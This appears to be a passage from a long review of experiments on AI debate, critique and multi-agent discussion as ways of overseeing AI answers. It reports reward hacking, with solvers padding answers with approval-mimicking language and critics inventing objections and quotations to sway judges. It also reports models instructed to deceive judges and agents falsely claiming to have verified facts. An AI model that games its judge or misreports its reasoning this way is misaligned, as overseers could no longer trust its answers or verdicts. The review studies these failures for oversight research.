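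The bottom row partly addresses this objection. Across the three groups, the 324 people who read a debate started close to 50%, gained ten points and finished clearly above chance. Ten points is a better estimate of debate's effect than the headline 16, although the researchers didn't plan the three groups as one experiment. The groups also differed a good deal, and the one that later talked to AIs gained only four points.

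Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions. Another 89 people read a debate on one point and then answered a question on a different point within the same subject. They got 58.4% right (95% interval: 49% to 67%). After correction for the number of tests, the p-value for a difference from chance was 1.0, so the result gives no good evidence of a difference.

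The claim of transfer depends on 58.4% being very close to 57.6%, the figure for people who answered on the point they had read about. But with groups this small, the true difference could be as large as 15 points in one direction or 13 in the other. The benefit may well carry over, and a larger experiment could test this.

### Why most AI judges gained less

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges. They tested each model both as it was and with instructions to hold a true or a false general belief. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

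| Judge | No induced belief | Induced beliefs, half of them false |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4%* | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 53.8% → 60.9%* |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1%* |

The results are less clear-cut than the paper's title, which contrasts people, who correct their judgements through debate, with weaker AI models, which do not. Without an induced belief, these models got 85% to 93% right before the debate, probably because their training data contained the facts. They therefore had far less room to improve than people did, and all five were still more accurate than the human judges afterwards. With induced beliefs, the models started near 50%, as people did. GPT-4o then gained seven points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained ten, about as much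 as the combined human groups.

Small open models did worse. None of the three improved significantly under any condition, and Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5% without any induced belief, so it abandoned many right answers after the debates. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, however, one of the three, Qwen2.5-7B, was 19 points more accurate after debates than after consultancy. The debaters in that experiment could quote from reference sources, and the model's accuracy was compared with its accuracy after consultancy, not with its own first answers.

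Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when it has to overturn a belief they already hold. If so, their result with human participants is much like those of the experiments with hidden texts. The participants knew little about the subjects and were told not to look anything up, so what the debaters had learnt in training was equivalent to the hidden story.

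### More than one judge

Carro and colleagues simulated panels of judges by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counting their votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

Voting makes the rise look larger than it was for individuals. A majority vote exaggerates its members' tendency, so it moved the starting figure further below 50% and the final figure further above it. The final figures are the useful ones to compare. The vote reached 62.5%, about four points above the 58.6% for individuals in the experiments that supplied the groups.

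Discussing the debate with other people did not improve the judges' accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%, but it raised their average confidence from 66 to 71 out of 100.

Panels made of copies of one model became less accurate when they had to agree. Forced consensus lowered the accuracy of panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 from 49.0% to 44.0%. The loss came mainly from panels in which most judges held the right answer, where accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. When the judges didn't have to agree, those who alone held the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for those who alone held the wrong answer.

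Panels that combined different models did better, and in those with seven judges, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers also gave these judges different invented backgrounds, so it isn't clear whether the mix of models or the backgrounds led to the better result. Using seven judges instead of three brought no significant improvement under any rule for combining their answers.

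### Letting a debater concede

In the human experiments, each debater had to defend an assigned answer to the end. The judge would hear an objection even if the answer was correct, so the disagreement itself was uninformative. The critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiment were free to agree, so their disagreement was evidence of an error even before the judge considered their arguments.

Jiang and colleagues go further and replace the contest with a joint search for the answer. Two strong models that have given different answers look for the premise or step on which their disagreement depends. After each exchange, each model either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. A weaker model, acting as judge, then reads the discussion and decides. On three sets of expert-level questions, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, the judges were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after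 an ordinary debate.

In the paper's formal set-up, one of the two answers is always right, so random guessing would score 50%. The ordinary debates did not help the weaker judges do better than that.

The reason for the improvement is easier to see in a simplified version of the paper's formula:

accuracy ≈ P(both models end with the right answer) + P(they still disagree) × q

Here q is the chance that the judge picks the right side of a dispute. In an ordinary debate the models always disagree, so accuracy is q, which is close to one half for a very weak judge. Suppose instead that the models agree on the right answer 40% of the time, agree on the wrong one 20% of the time and disagree the other 40%, and that q is 0.55. Accuracy is then 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.55 = 62%, compared with 55% for an ordinary debate.

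Most of the 62% in this example comes from cases where the judge only has to accept what the models have agreed on. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and they acknowledge that a dishonest model would threaten their method as much as it threatens debate. Their result is good evidence that capable models can settle some disagreements between themselves. It is weaker evidence that a judge could supervise them, because a judge who accepts every agreement would miss any error the models agree on.

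### One critique or a whole debate

Of these experiments, only Elasky and colleagues' compared a full debate with a single critique. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether or not it read the later speeches, and the difference in macro-F1 was too small to detect. For the Opus models, one critique and a verdict cost about $0.76 per puzzle, while a full debate cost $1.55. Consultancy cost $1.48 and produced worse verdicts than the single critique.

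With untrained models, when the judge can see the whole problem, the help therefore comes from one good critique. Replies from the solver add no measurable benefit, and the critique helps only when the critic knows more than the judge and the judge uses the critique.

However, the experiment gave solvers few chances to help the judge by replying. A reply matters most when the critic attacks a right answer, and in the successful pairings the critics rejected only about 1% to 5% of right answers. In one of these cases, an Opus critic solved a grid puzzle correctly but then misread a 6 in the solver's grid as a 7. The solver quoted the row again, and the critic repeated its mistake. A judge can see who is right by looking at the quoted row, but such cases were too rare to affect the averages.

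People may need the reply more than these models did. The human judges in the COVID-19 and science experiments always saw three rounds, so those results don't show what a single critique would have achieved. But some of the COVID-19 consultancy sessions resembled a single critique, because a consultant argued for the wrong answer to a judge who had started with the right one. Only 49.3% of those judges kept the right answer. Judges abandoned the right answer far less often in the debates, where one side always defended it. A critic that benefits from winning will object to right answers more often than Elasky and colleagues' critics did, so the judge will need the other side's reply more.

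## Does debate still help when the debaters are trained to win?

An untrained critic may occasionally mislead a judge by accident, but training can make it do so regularly, which is how judge exploitation begins. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, but 90% of wrong answers written in one particular style. If an untrained model uses that style once in a thousand answers, a test of the judge will barely detect the weakness. But reinforcement learning will reward wrong answers in that style more often than right answers, so the model will use the style more and more. Elasky and colleagues used untrained critics and did not study the effects of training, so a judge that did well in their study could still be a poor source of reward.

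Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method from the start. They expected self-play, in which a model competes with copies of itself, to give both sides gradually harder tasks, because each side starts against a weak opponent and has to improve whenever the other does. They pointed to the success of self-play in Go and chess. However, the rules of those games determine the winner regardless of playing style, whereas a debate is decided by a judge who can be wrong.

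### Early training on hidden stories

One early attempt, by Anthropic (2023), combined self-play with a judge trained extensively on questions with known answers. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) report in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that this attempt didn't significantly improve the judge's accuracy. Their own experiment was the first to find an improvement.

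The researchers used questions about short stories that the judge couldn't read. One debater defended the right answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one, and each gave two speeches. The debaters were copies of a small open model, Llama 3 8B, and the judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had trained on human verdicts from earlier studies.

At each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches. The researchers continued the debate from each one and recorded how confident the judge became in that debater's answer. If the two speeches led to average confidences r₁ and r₂, they trained the model to prefer the first with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−7(r₁ − r₂))). For confidences of 0.8 and 0.6, that is about 80%. They did not use the right answers to train the debaters.

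The fully trained debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31% before this stage of training. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Consultants trained in the same way also became more convincing, but the judge's accuracy did not improve.

To test how much the exchange between the debaters contributed, the researchers also had two consultants argue for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches. The figures are averages over all stages of training.

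| What the judge read | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, right half the time | 68% |
| Two consultants, judged separately, with the scores averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants in one transcript | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Seven of the nine points between the top and bottom rows came from hearing a case for both answers. Debates in which each side gave one speech and could not reply to the other produced verdicts as accurate as full debates did. Refutation, which Irving and colleagues had considered the main reason debate would work, seems to have contributed very little here.

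The opponent may have mattered more for what the models learnt. Trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as untrained ones. Trained consultants quoted less, and 98% of the material they quoted in their second speech repeated quotations from their first. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the speeches to a different judge, an untrained GPT-4o. Debaters that did well with the first judge also did well with the second (a correlation of 0.98), but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. The consultants had apparently learnt some habits that worked mainly on the judge they trained with, which is an early sign of judge exploitation. These results come from an 8-billion-parameter model finding quotations in stories, a task on which debate had already done well without training.

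### A solver and a critic in one model

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a harder test. It had no hidden text, the solver chose its own answer, and training ran long enough for the models to learn to exploit the judge. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students.

A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both solver and critic, with different instructions for each role. The solver reasoned in private and wrote a solution. The critic read it, also reasoned in private, and replied in at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not changed by training. It could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems by itself. The model in training started slightly below that level but soon overtook it.

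Each side's reward was its share of the judge's eight votes, with penalties for breaking the format. The critic was also penalized for running over the word limit. For each problem, the training program picked one of the two turns at random, kept anything before it fixed, had the model write several versions of that turn, and compared the rewards they led to. About half of each batch therefore trained the solver and the other half the critic, and both halves updated the same weights.

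The researchers compared this with two simpler methods. In the baseline, the same judge assessed the solver's answers without a critic. In the other, a program rewarded the solver for matching the true answer, which gives a rough upper limit on what a judge could achieve.

In the baseline, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver had learnt to fill its solutions with confident language and remarks that imitated a judge's approval. These remarks appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

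In one late example, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile, to which the boss adds letters 1 to 9 in order during the day. Letter 8 has been typed by lunchtime, and the question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The solver assumed that letter 9 would always be typed first after lunch, and got 2⁷ = 128. It repeatedly said that the logic was sound, and the judge accepted the answer. The right answer is 704. A critic could have pointed out in one sentence that the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or may type some of the older letters before it arrives.

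When there was a critic, it sometimes did this. In one debate, the solver minimised an expression by assuming that a sum could take its lowest apparent value. The critic replied that no real numbers produce that value. The judge checked the claim at length and rejected the solver's answer.

With a critic, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth held roughly steady for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed close to its peak. Kenton and colleagues consider this stability more important than the height of the peak, because developers without an answer key can't see accuracy start to fall and so don't know when to stop training.

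### How much of the gap debate closed

The table gives the solver's peak accuracy on held-out problems.

| Source of reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge with a critic | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Debate therefore recovered 45% of the difference between training on the judge alone and training on true answers:

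(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%

Both differences are small, so their ratio is uncertain. The published intervals allow a ratio anywhere from about 17% to 79%. Even that range is too narrow, because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent and the top figure comes from a single run. We can be fairly confident that debate had the higher peak in this experiment, but much less confident that it closes about half of the gap.

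These results also depended on the word limit. In preliminary runs without one, the critiques grew longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. A solver that loses whatever it writes can't learn which of its answers are better. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably teach the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. But a 150-word limit may leave an honest critic too little room to explain a subtle error.

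The experiment covers only mathematics, where a final answer is either right or wrong. This makes the judge's task clear, but it can weaken the critic. A solver may reach the right answer by bad reasoning, so a critic that finds a false step hasn't shown that the answer is wrong, and the judge may have to solve the problem itself. In a dispute over a research plan or a summary, a false step might matter more, but there would be no agreed answer to check a persuasive critic against.

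### Whether slower learning explains the stability

To keep the two-player debate training stable, Kenton and colleagues used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the weights. Also, only half of each batch trained the solver. If a step's effect were proportional to both the learning rate and the share of the batch used, each debate step would change the solver's weights about an eighth as much as a baseline step. A whole debate run would then correspond to the first eighth of a baseline run, and exploitation might not have had time to develop.

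Two observations suggest that this isn't the full explanation. First, the debate-trained solver's accuracy levelled off after about 40% of the steps, above the highest level the baseline reached, and stayed there. A solver going through the same changes more slowly should have peaked at about the same accuracy as the baseline. Second, the researchers matched solvers and critics from different points in training. Later solvers beat a given critic more often until about 40% of the way through, and later critics beat a given solver more often until about 25%. Both then largely stopped improving, so the stable accuracy wasn't just an early stage of a slower process. The matches also showed no clear sign of the cycle that Irving and colleagues had feared, in which critics forget how to expose lies.

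But besides slowing training, a lower learning rate may lead to a different and better solution, and may make a model less likely to learn a trick that fools the judge. Kenton and colleagues don't describe a baseline at the lower rate, which would be the obvious control. The lower rate could therefore explain part of the stability, and perhaps some of the two-point gain.

Other evidence suggests that the baseline's problem isn't easy to fix. When the researchers showed the judge two solutions at once and asked which was better, the solver exploited the judge even faster. Requiring short numbered steps also made things worse. When they trained on only a fifth of the problems, exploitation developed sooner. Their explanation is that a judge's weakness may be the same on every problem, so a trick learnt on a few can spread to all of them, whereas mathematical skill has to be learnt one kind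 of problem at a time.

### A weaker judge and a right of reply

In a second experiment, the researchers removed the judge's private reasoning and limited its written verdict to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. They compared a solver alone, a solver with a critic, and a solver that also replied to its critic. The judge's reliability held up best with the reply, less well with only a critic, and worst with neither. Accuracy followed the same order. With the reply, accuracy under the weakened judge was almost the same as under the standard judge with only a critic.

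Adding a reply had made no difference with the standard judge. Elasky and colleagues had found the same with untrained models, but their critics seldom attacked a right answer. Here, the critic facing the weakened judge constantly bluffed, inventing quotations and accusing the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed it. A reply from the solver gives such a judge a reason to recheck the mathematics.

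Differences in how fast the opening solution learns complicate this comparison too. Since the program trains each turn equally often, the opening solution gets all of the training in the baseline, half when there is a critic and a third when the solver also replies. The version with a reply is the most stable, but its opening solution also learns most slowly. The replies weren't especially well argued either, since the solver learnt to answer with capital letters and accusations.

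### Instructions that training overrode

The researchers also instructed the solver to deceive the judge with a convincing wrong answer. At first it did so, and it mentioned the instruction in some solutions. Training then raised its accuracy to about the same peak as without the instruction, with or without a critic, apparently because giving right answers was the easier way to win. The judge again stayed reliable for longer with the critic.

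Kenton and colleagues also told the critic to always argue for the wrong verdict to the weakened judge. The solver's accuracy still reached roughly its usual peak, but the judge did worse because the critic kept inventing errors despite training. They call this a mild test. A model that learnt to deceive during earlier training may not stop as easily as one that was only told to deceive.

Training overrode a good instruction in the same way. The critic's usual instructions called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded and behaved just like a critic told to find the strongest evidence against every solution. In one late debate, the solver correctly found the two values of x for which three expressions form a geometric sequence. The critic objected that the solver had mishandled a special case, though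 the solver had checked it. This time the judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection.

The reward explains the change. If the critic confirms a right answer and all eight votes go to the solver, the critic gets 0. If it makes up an objection and one vote changes, it gets 0.125. Honest confirmation never gets a higher reward than a made-up objection, so making up objections is the better policy even if they only occasionally change a vote.

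This is discouraging for anyone who hopes debate training will make a model self-critical. A self-critical reasoner has to recognise when an objection fails, but in this game the critic is never rewarded for examining an answer closely and finding nothing wrong, so it only practises opposing. The critic did learn to label solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when the researchers trained it on the true answers. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it learnt only slowly, perhaps because the judge's votes were too noisy or its opinions too hard to change.

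The solver's results are more encouraging but hard to interpret. Its accuracy was measured on its first solutions, written before any criticism, so it did become better at avoiding errors without help. It might have learnt to anticipate objections, as the developmental account would predict. But training on true answers, with no critic, raised its accuracy further, so learning to solve the problems is enough to explain the improvement. The researchers report no test of whether debate training also made the solver better at catching mistakes in its own drafts.

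### Better answers from a less reliable judge

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker model as judge. In that experiment the solver's accuracy also rose, but the critic learnt to win with spurious objections and the judge became less reliable, whereas the reliability of Kenton and colleagues' judge stayed stable.

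It may seem odd that a solver can improve while its judge gets worse. The solver learns from the difference between the rewards for its right and wrong answers, and that difference can survive even when the critic wins most debates. Here is an invented example, in which 80% of the solver's answers are right:

| | Honest critic | Critic that bluffs |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 90% | 30% |
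| Wrong answers accepted | 50% | 5% |
| Judge's accuracy | 82% | 43% |
| Solver's advantage from being right | 40 points | 25 points |

The bluffing critic makes the judge less accurate than a coin toss, but the solver still gets more reward for right answers than for wrong ones. A developer who only wants a better solver might accept this, but someone who wants to read the debate and rely on the verdict could not.

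Kenton and colleagues attribute the different outcomes mainly to how hard the problems were. The model that Wells and colleagues trained could already solve most of its problems, and they limited its private reasoning to 768 tokens (short pieces of text), probably to give it something to learn. If 90% of a solver's answers are right, an honest critic has no error to report in nine debates out of ten, so nearly all the reward a critic could earn comes from attacking right answers. If a third of the answers are wrong, a critic can earn much more reward by finding real errors.

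This can't be the only reason, because Kenton and colleagues saw the same kind of bluffing on their harder problems when they weakened the judge. A critic seems to need both real errors to find and a judge that can dismiss false ones. The two teams also used different models and training methods, so we can't separate these causes by comparing their results.

### Searching instead of training

Training runs are expensive, so the research group Arcadia Alignment used best-of-n selection as a substitute in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026). A model writes n answers and keeps the one the judge scores highest. Like training, increasing n favours whatever the judge scores highly, but it doesn't change the model's weights.

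For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. This cost about $500 a question, so the main experiment covered only 28 questions on programming, formal proofs in Lean and grid puzzles. A weaker model judged each exchange by estimating the probability that the solution was right. If n solutions are drawn at random, with replacement, from a pool of N, the one ranked kth from the worst is the best of the draws with probability (k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ. With N = 50 and n = 10, the solution the judge ranks highest has an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% for a single random draw.

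Without a critic, stronger selection made the chosen programs more convincing but less often correct. Adding a critic reversed this. Adding a reply as well raised accuracy further on programs and puzzles but lowered it on Lean proofs. Letting the solver think for longer instead of debating helped less on programs and puzzles but more on proofs.

However, choosing the most damaging critiques brought no measurable improvement over using ordinary ones. To see why it might not, suppose three critiques leave the judge's confidence in solution A at 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, and its confidence in solution B at 0.5 each time. Averaging favours A (0.6 against 0.5), while the harshest critique favours B (0.5 against 0.2). The harshest critique is the better guide if it found a real flaw in A, but not if it misled the judge. A follow-up comment on the post reports that most of the benefit of extra critiques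 came from averaging over them, and that choosing the harshest added little except on programs with replies.

Selection can even reward a critic for a mistake. One program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. For a centre with two neighbours, the formula gives 6. One critic wrongly concluded that 6 was correct, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. When another critic said the true value was 4, the judge's estimate fell to zero. The true value is 5, since reaching the first neighbour takes one step and crossing to the other takes four on average. The judge was right to reject the program, but it relied on a wrong calculation that it had no room to check because it had to answer in one word.

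Arcadia Alignment's result seems to conflict with the findings of Kenton and colleagues. Their preliminary runs with frozen critics did no better than the baseline, and they concluded that the critic has to train alongside the solver. The difference may lie in how strongly each method optimizes the solver. Best-of-n selection only chooses among answers the model already writes, and it treats each question separately, so it can't develop a trick that works across questions. Reinforcement learning can develop one, so a solver that trains long enough against a fixed critic may learn to get past it. Arcadia Alignment suggests that a stronger critic might matter only once the solver starts to exploit the ordinary one, but its experiments with critics didn't reach that point.

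## Do models correct one another by talking, or does voting do the work?

When agents talk, one that has made a mistake may adopt a better argument from another's answer. But a vote among several answers is often more accurate than a single answer even if the agents never talk, so the question is what talking adds.

### How a discussion can correct an error

The method that Du and colleagues first circulated in 2023 uses the same instructions for every task. Each copy of the model reads the others' full answers and treats them as advice when it revises its own. The method takes the majority answer only if the copies still disagree at the end.

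In one example, two copies of ChatGPT were asked for the total number of gems in a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The correct total is 175 + 140 + 280 = 595. One copy found this at once, while the other reached 225 by trial and error. After reading the correct solution, the second copy corrected the number of rubies but miscounted the emeralds and answered 560. It reached 595 in the next round. The first copy never changed its answer.

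The table shows their main results for GPT-3.5, with three agents and two rounds.

| Test | One answer | One agent criticising itself | Vote without discussion | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0% | 72.1% | 75.0% | 81.8% |
| Grade-school maths | 77.0% | 75.0% | 81.0% | 85.0% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 63.9% | 57.7% | 67.0% | 71.1% |
| Legal chess moves | 29.3% | 38.8% | 36.0% | 45.2% |
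| Biographies | 66.0% | 68.3% | – | 73.8% |

Du and colleagues describe discussion as a combination of self-criticism and repeated attempts, and stress that it does more than spread an answer one agent already has. Asked for 10 + 20 × 23 + 3 − 11 × 18, two copies of a model first answered 269 and 369. After an exchange, both gave the right answer, 275, which a vote on their first answers could not have produced.

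For questions of fact, they offer another explanation. When the model was unsure, its copies gave different answers and quickly changed them. It was very hard to persuade a copy to change its answer if all of them had agreed from the start. Discussion therefore tends to remove the claims the model is least sure of, which is useful in a biography, where there is no single answer to vote on.

The copies can also agree on something false, or keep an error that no other copy challenges. One copy wrongly wrote that the computer scientist David S. Johnson won the Turing Award in 2013, and repeated it after the discussion. When two copies disagreed about whether another computer scientist was born in Spain or Cuba, both settled on Cuba and claimed to have confirmed it by further research, though they had only read each other's answers. An agent's account of why it changed its mind may therefore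 not be true.

Discussion's lead over voting was also uncertain. It was about four points in grade-school maths and on the exam questions, where each figure had a margin of error of roughly four points or more. The leads in arithmetic and chess were larger. But the vote used three answers, while the discussion used at least six and made the agents read one another's work, so the two methods didn't use equal compute.

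### Counting the votes before anyone talks

In August 2025, Choi and colleagues compared voting and discussion on seven tests, including arithmetic, medical exam questions and common sense. Five copies of a small model answered each question, and the researchers counted their votes before any discussion and after two, three or five rounds of it. In some versions each agent read only a few of the others' answers, and in others a central agent combined the answers.

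| Average accuracy on seven tests | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| All agents read all answers, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| All agents read all answers, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Agents read a few neighbours, two rounds | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Central agent combines answers, two rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |

Voting had the highest average for both models, although it required only five answers. Five agents that each answer once and revise twice write 15.

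The results differed by subject, which the averages don't show. In the two-round version where all agents read all answers, Qwen's whole deficit for discussion relative to voting came from arithmetic and grade-school maths. On the other five tests, discussion was 1.3 points ahead on average, which could easily be chance with 126 to 300 questions per test. Llama did better with voting on five of the seven tests. The results are good evidence that voting is the better default for these models, but they don't show that discussion is harmful on every kind of question.

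Choi and colleagues also found that the result could reverse depending on how a program extracted the final answer from each agent's text. Such programs sometimes miss a correct answer. With the extraction method used by Du and colleagues, Qwen scored 67.0% on grade-school maths by voting and 75.3% after discussion. When the agents had to put their final answer in a fixed format, it scored 94.0% by voting and 88.7% after discussion. This makes the small gains in the 2023 experiments harder to trust, though it doesn't prove that they came from extraction errors, because those experiments used a different model.

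### Why talking can leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a model in which each agent has an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The agent answers by drawing a ball at random and putting it back. It then reads the group's answers, including its own, and adds one ball of the matching colour for each answer. An answer that many agents gave therefore becomes more likely in the next round.

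Suppose that every agent starts with the same urn of A balls, and that a share p of them stand for the right answer. The agents read n answers, of which c are right. The new share of right balls is:

(pA + c) / (A + n)

Each answer had a probability p of being right, so c is np on average. The expected new share is then (pA + np) / (A + n), which equals p. If all the agents read the same answers, their urns stay identical, and the argument applies to every later round. This makes the process a martingale, meaning that the expected next value always equals the current one. A particular discussion may move towards the truth or away from it, but the average change is zero.

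Suppose, for example, that three agents choose between two answers and each is independently right 60% of the time. Without discussion, the majority is right with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 64.8%. To model discussion, each agent gets an urn with three balls for the right answer and two for the wrong one, and the agents read one another's answers once.

| Right answers among the three | Probability | Each agent's new chance of being right |
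|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 3/8 = 37.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4/8 = 50% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5/8 = 62.5% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 6/8 = 75% |

Weighted by their probabilities, the new chances average exactly 60%, so the exchange doesn't make an agent more accurate on average. It makes the final vote slightly less accurate, at 64.2%, because the agents have all read the same answers and are more likely to be wrong at the same time.

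The crucial assumption is that a right answer attracts other agents no more strongly than a wrong one. Under this assumption, the agent that finds the counterexample n = 6 in the flawed proof about divisibility by 12 would add one ball to each urn, just like an agent that gives no reason. Talking helps only if the reasons for right answers tend to be more convincing. The next table repeats the example with one kind of answer adding two balls instead of one.

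| After one exchange | One agent right | Majority right |
|---|---|---|
| Right and wrong answers count equally | 60.0% | 64.2% |
| Right answers count double | 66.3% | 72.4% |
| Wrong answers count double | 53.5% | 54.7% |

If discussion moderately favoured the truth, it would therefore be clearly better than voting, and if it favoured error to a similar degree, it would be much worse. Judged debate raises the same dispute, but here the agents themselves have to recognise the better argument.

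The proof also assumes that the agents start out identical and all read one another. If they start with different beliefs, an individual's expected accuracy can change, as when a weak agent learns from a strong one. But the strong agent also reads the weak one's answers, so the group's average expected accuracy stays the same as long as all the urns are the same size and everyone reads everyone. Mixing different agents raises that average only if the better ones are also more persuasive.

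To test how much favoring correct answers could help, Choi and colleagues used the answer key to freeze each agent's answer once it was right. After five rounds, Qwen's average accuracy was about 83%, compared with 71% for ordinary discussion. Nobody has the answer key in practice, so they also tried letting agents keep an answer that matched the majority, or copy the majority 30% of the time. These versions reached about 76%, just below the plain vote. One would expect this, because the vote already uses all the information in the majority answer.

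The model fits the data only partly. From the first to the fifth round, the agents' average accuracy was nearly constant on most tests, but Qwen's fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic. Accuracy may also have dropped sharply before the first published round. In arithmetic, Qwen averaged 54.0% in round 1 but 81.4% when answering alone. If round 1 means the first exchange, as it does in the paper's notation, reading other answers made Qwen much less accurate. Some of that drop may have been technical, because the agents could write at most 512 tokens and a longer reply would have been cut off before its final answer.

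### Discussion compared with a second look

An agent in a discussion sees other agents' reasoning and also gets a second chance at the question. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) separated these two effects. Ten copies of a small model answered a question, revised their answers twice, and voted. In the discussion condition, each copy read the other nine answers. In isolated self-correction, it saw only its own previous answer. In a noise control, it read other agents' reasoning about unrelated problems. The tests were GSM-Hard, which replaces the numbers in school maths problems with larger, less common ones, and MMLU-Hard, a set of difficult exam questions.

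| Test and model | One answer | Discussion | Unrelated reasoning | Revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
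| MMLU-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Revising alone beat discussion in every row. Discussion was significantly worse than the better of the two controls for Qwen and Ministral, but not for Llama. These tests treat three runs on the same questions as separate evidence, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

Qwen's accuracy on GSM-Hard more than doubled with discussion (first two columns), but it rose slightly more when the agents did not read one another's answers (last column). The first prompt limited their reasoning to four lines, so much of the gain may have come from having more room to think.

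Discussion also used more tokens. On GSM-Hard, Qwen used 18,240 tokens per problem in discussion, 3.4 times the 5,396 it used when revising alone. Almost all of the extra tokens were text that the agents read, which usually costs less than text they write. If written tokens cost four times as much as read tokens, discussion would cost about 2.1 times as much as revising alone.

Giving a single agent more room to write was sometimes even more efficient. On MMLU-Hard, one Qwen agent with ten times the usual writing limit used only 619 tokens and reached 66.7% accuracy, the same as ten agents revising alone. But on GSM-Hard the same method reached only 43.5%, well below the accuracy of the discussion.

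Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute much of the failure to conformity, since Qwen's agents adopted the most common answer among their peers 73% of the time on GSM-Hard and 86% on MMLU-Hard. These rates don't distinguish agents that adopted the answer because of a good argument from agents that adopted it because most of their peers had given it.

On MMLU-Hard, Qwen's agents gave up 12.9% of their right answers and corrected 18.9% of their wrong ones. About 60% of the agents were right at first, so out of every 100, about eight lost a right answer (12.9% of 60) and about eight found one (18.9% of 40). The discussion changed which agents were right but left the total about the same, much as in the urn model. The paper instead treats the changes as a gain for individual agents that was then lost in the vote.

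Ministral's results on GSM-Hard were much worse than the urn model predicts. Its agents gave up 70% of their right answers after reading their peers' responses. In 100 cases, the group got the right answer when its members revised alone but the wrong one after discussion. At least one agent had been right at the start in 96 of these cases. In 56, most of the agents had been right, so an immediate vote would have given the correct answer.

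The large advantage of revising alone in the main results may depend on the settings. In an early run on MMLU-Hard, Ministral's agents could write only 350 tokens, and 82% of their final replies in discussion were unreadable because they ran out of space. Raising the limit reduced the advantage of revising alone from 26.3 points to 3.3. When the researchers increased the randomness of Qwen's answers on MMLU-Hard, revising alone scored 60.0% and discussion 61.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

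### Agents that give up right answers

Groups of different models have the same problem. In September 2025, *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* reported tests of groups of three, using various combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker Mistral 7B. The table shows the accuracy of the vote in some of these groups before and after two rounds of discussion.

| Group | Common sense | MMLU | Grade-school maths |
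|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Three Llama | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
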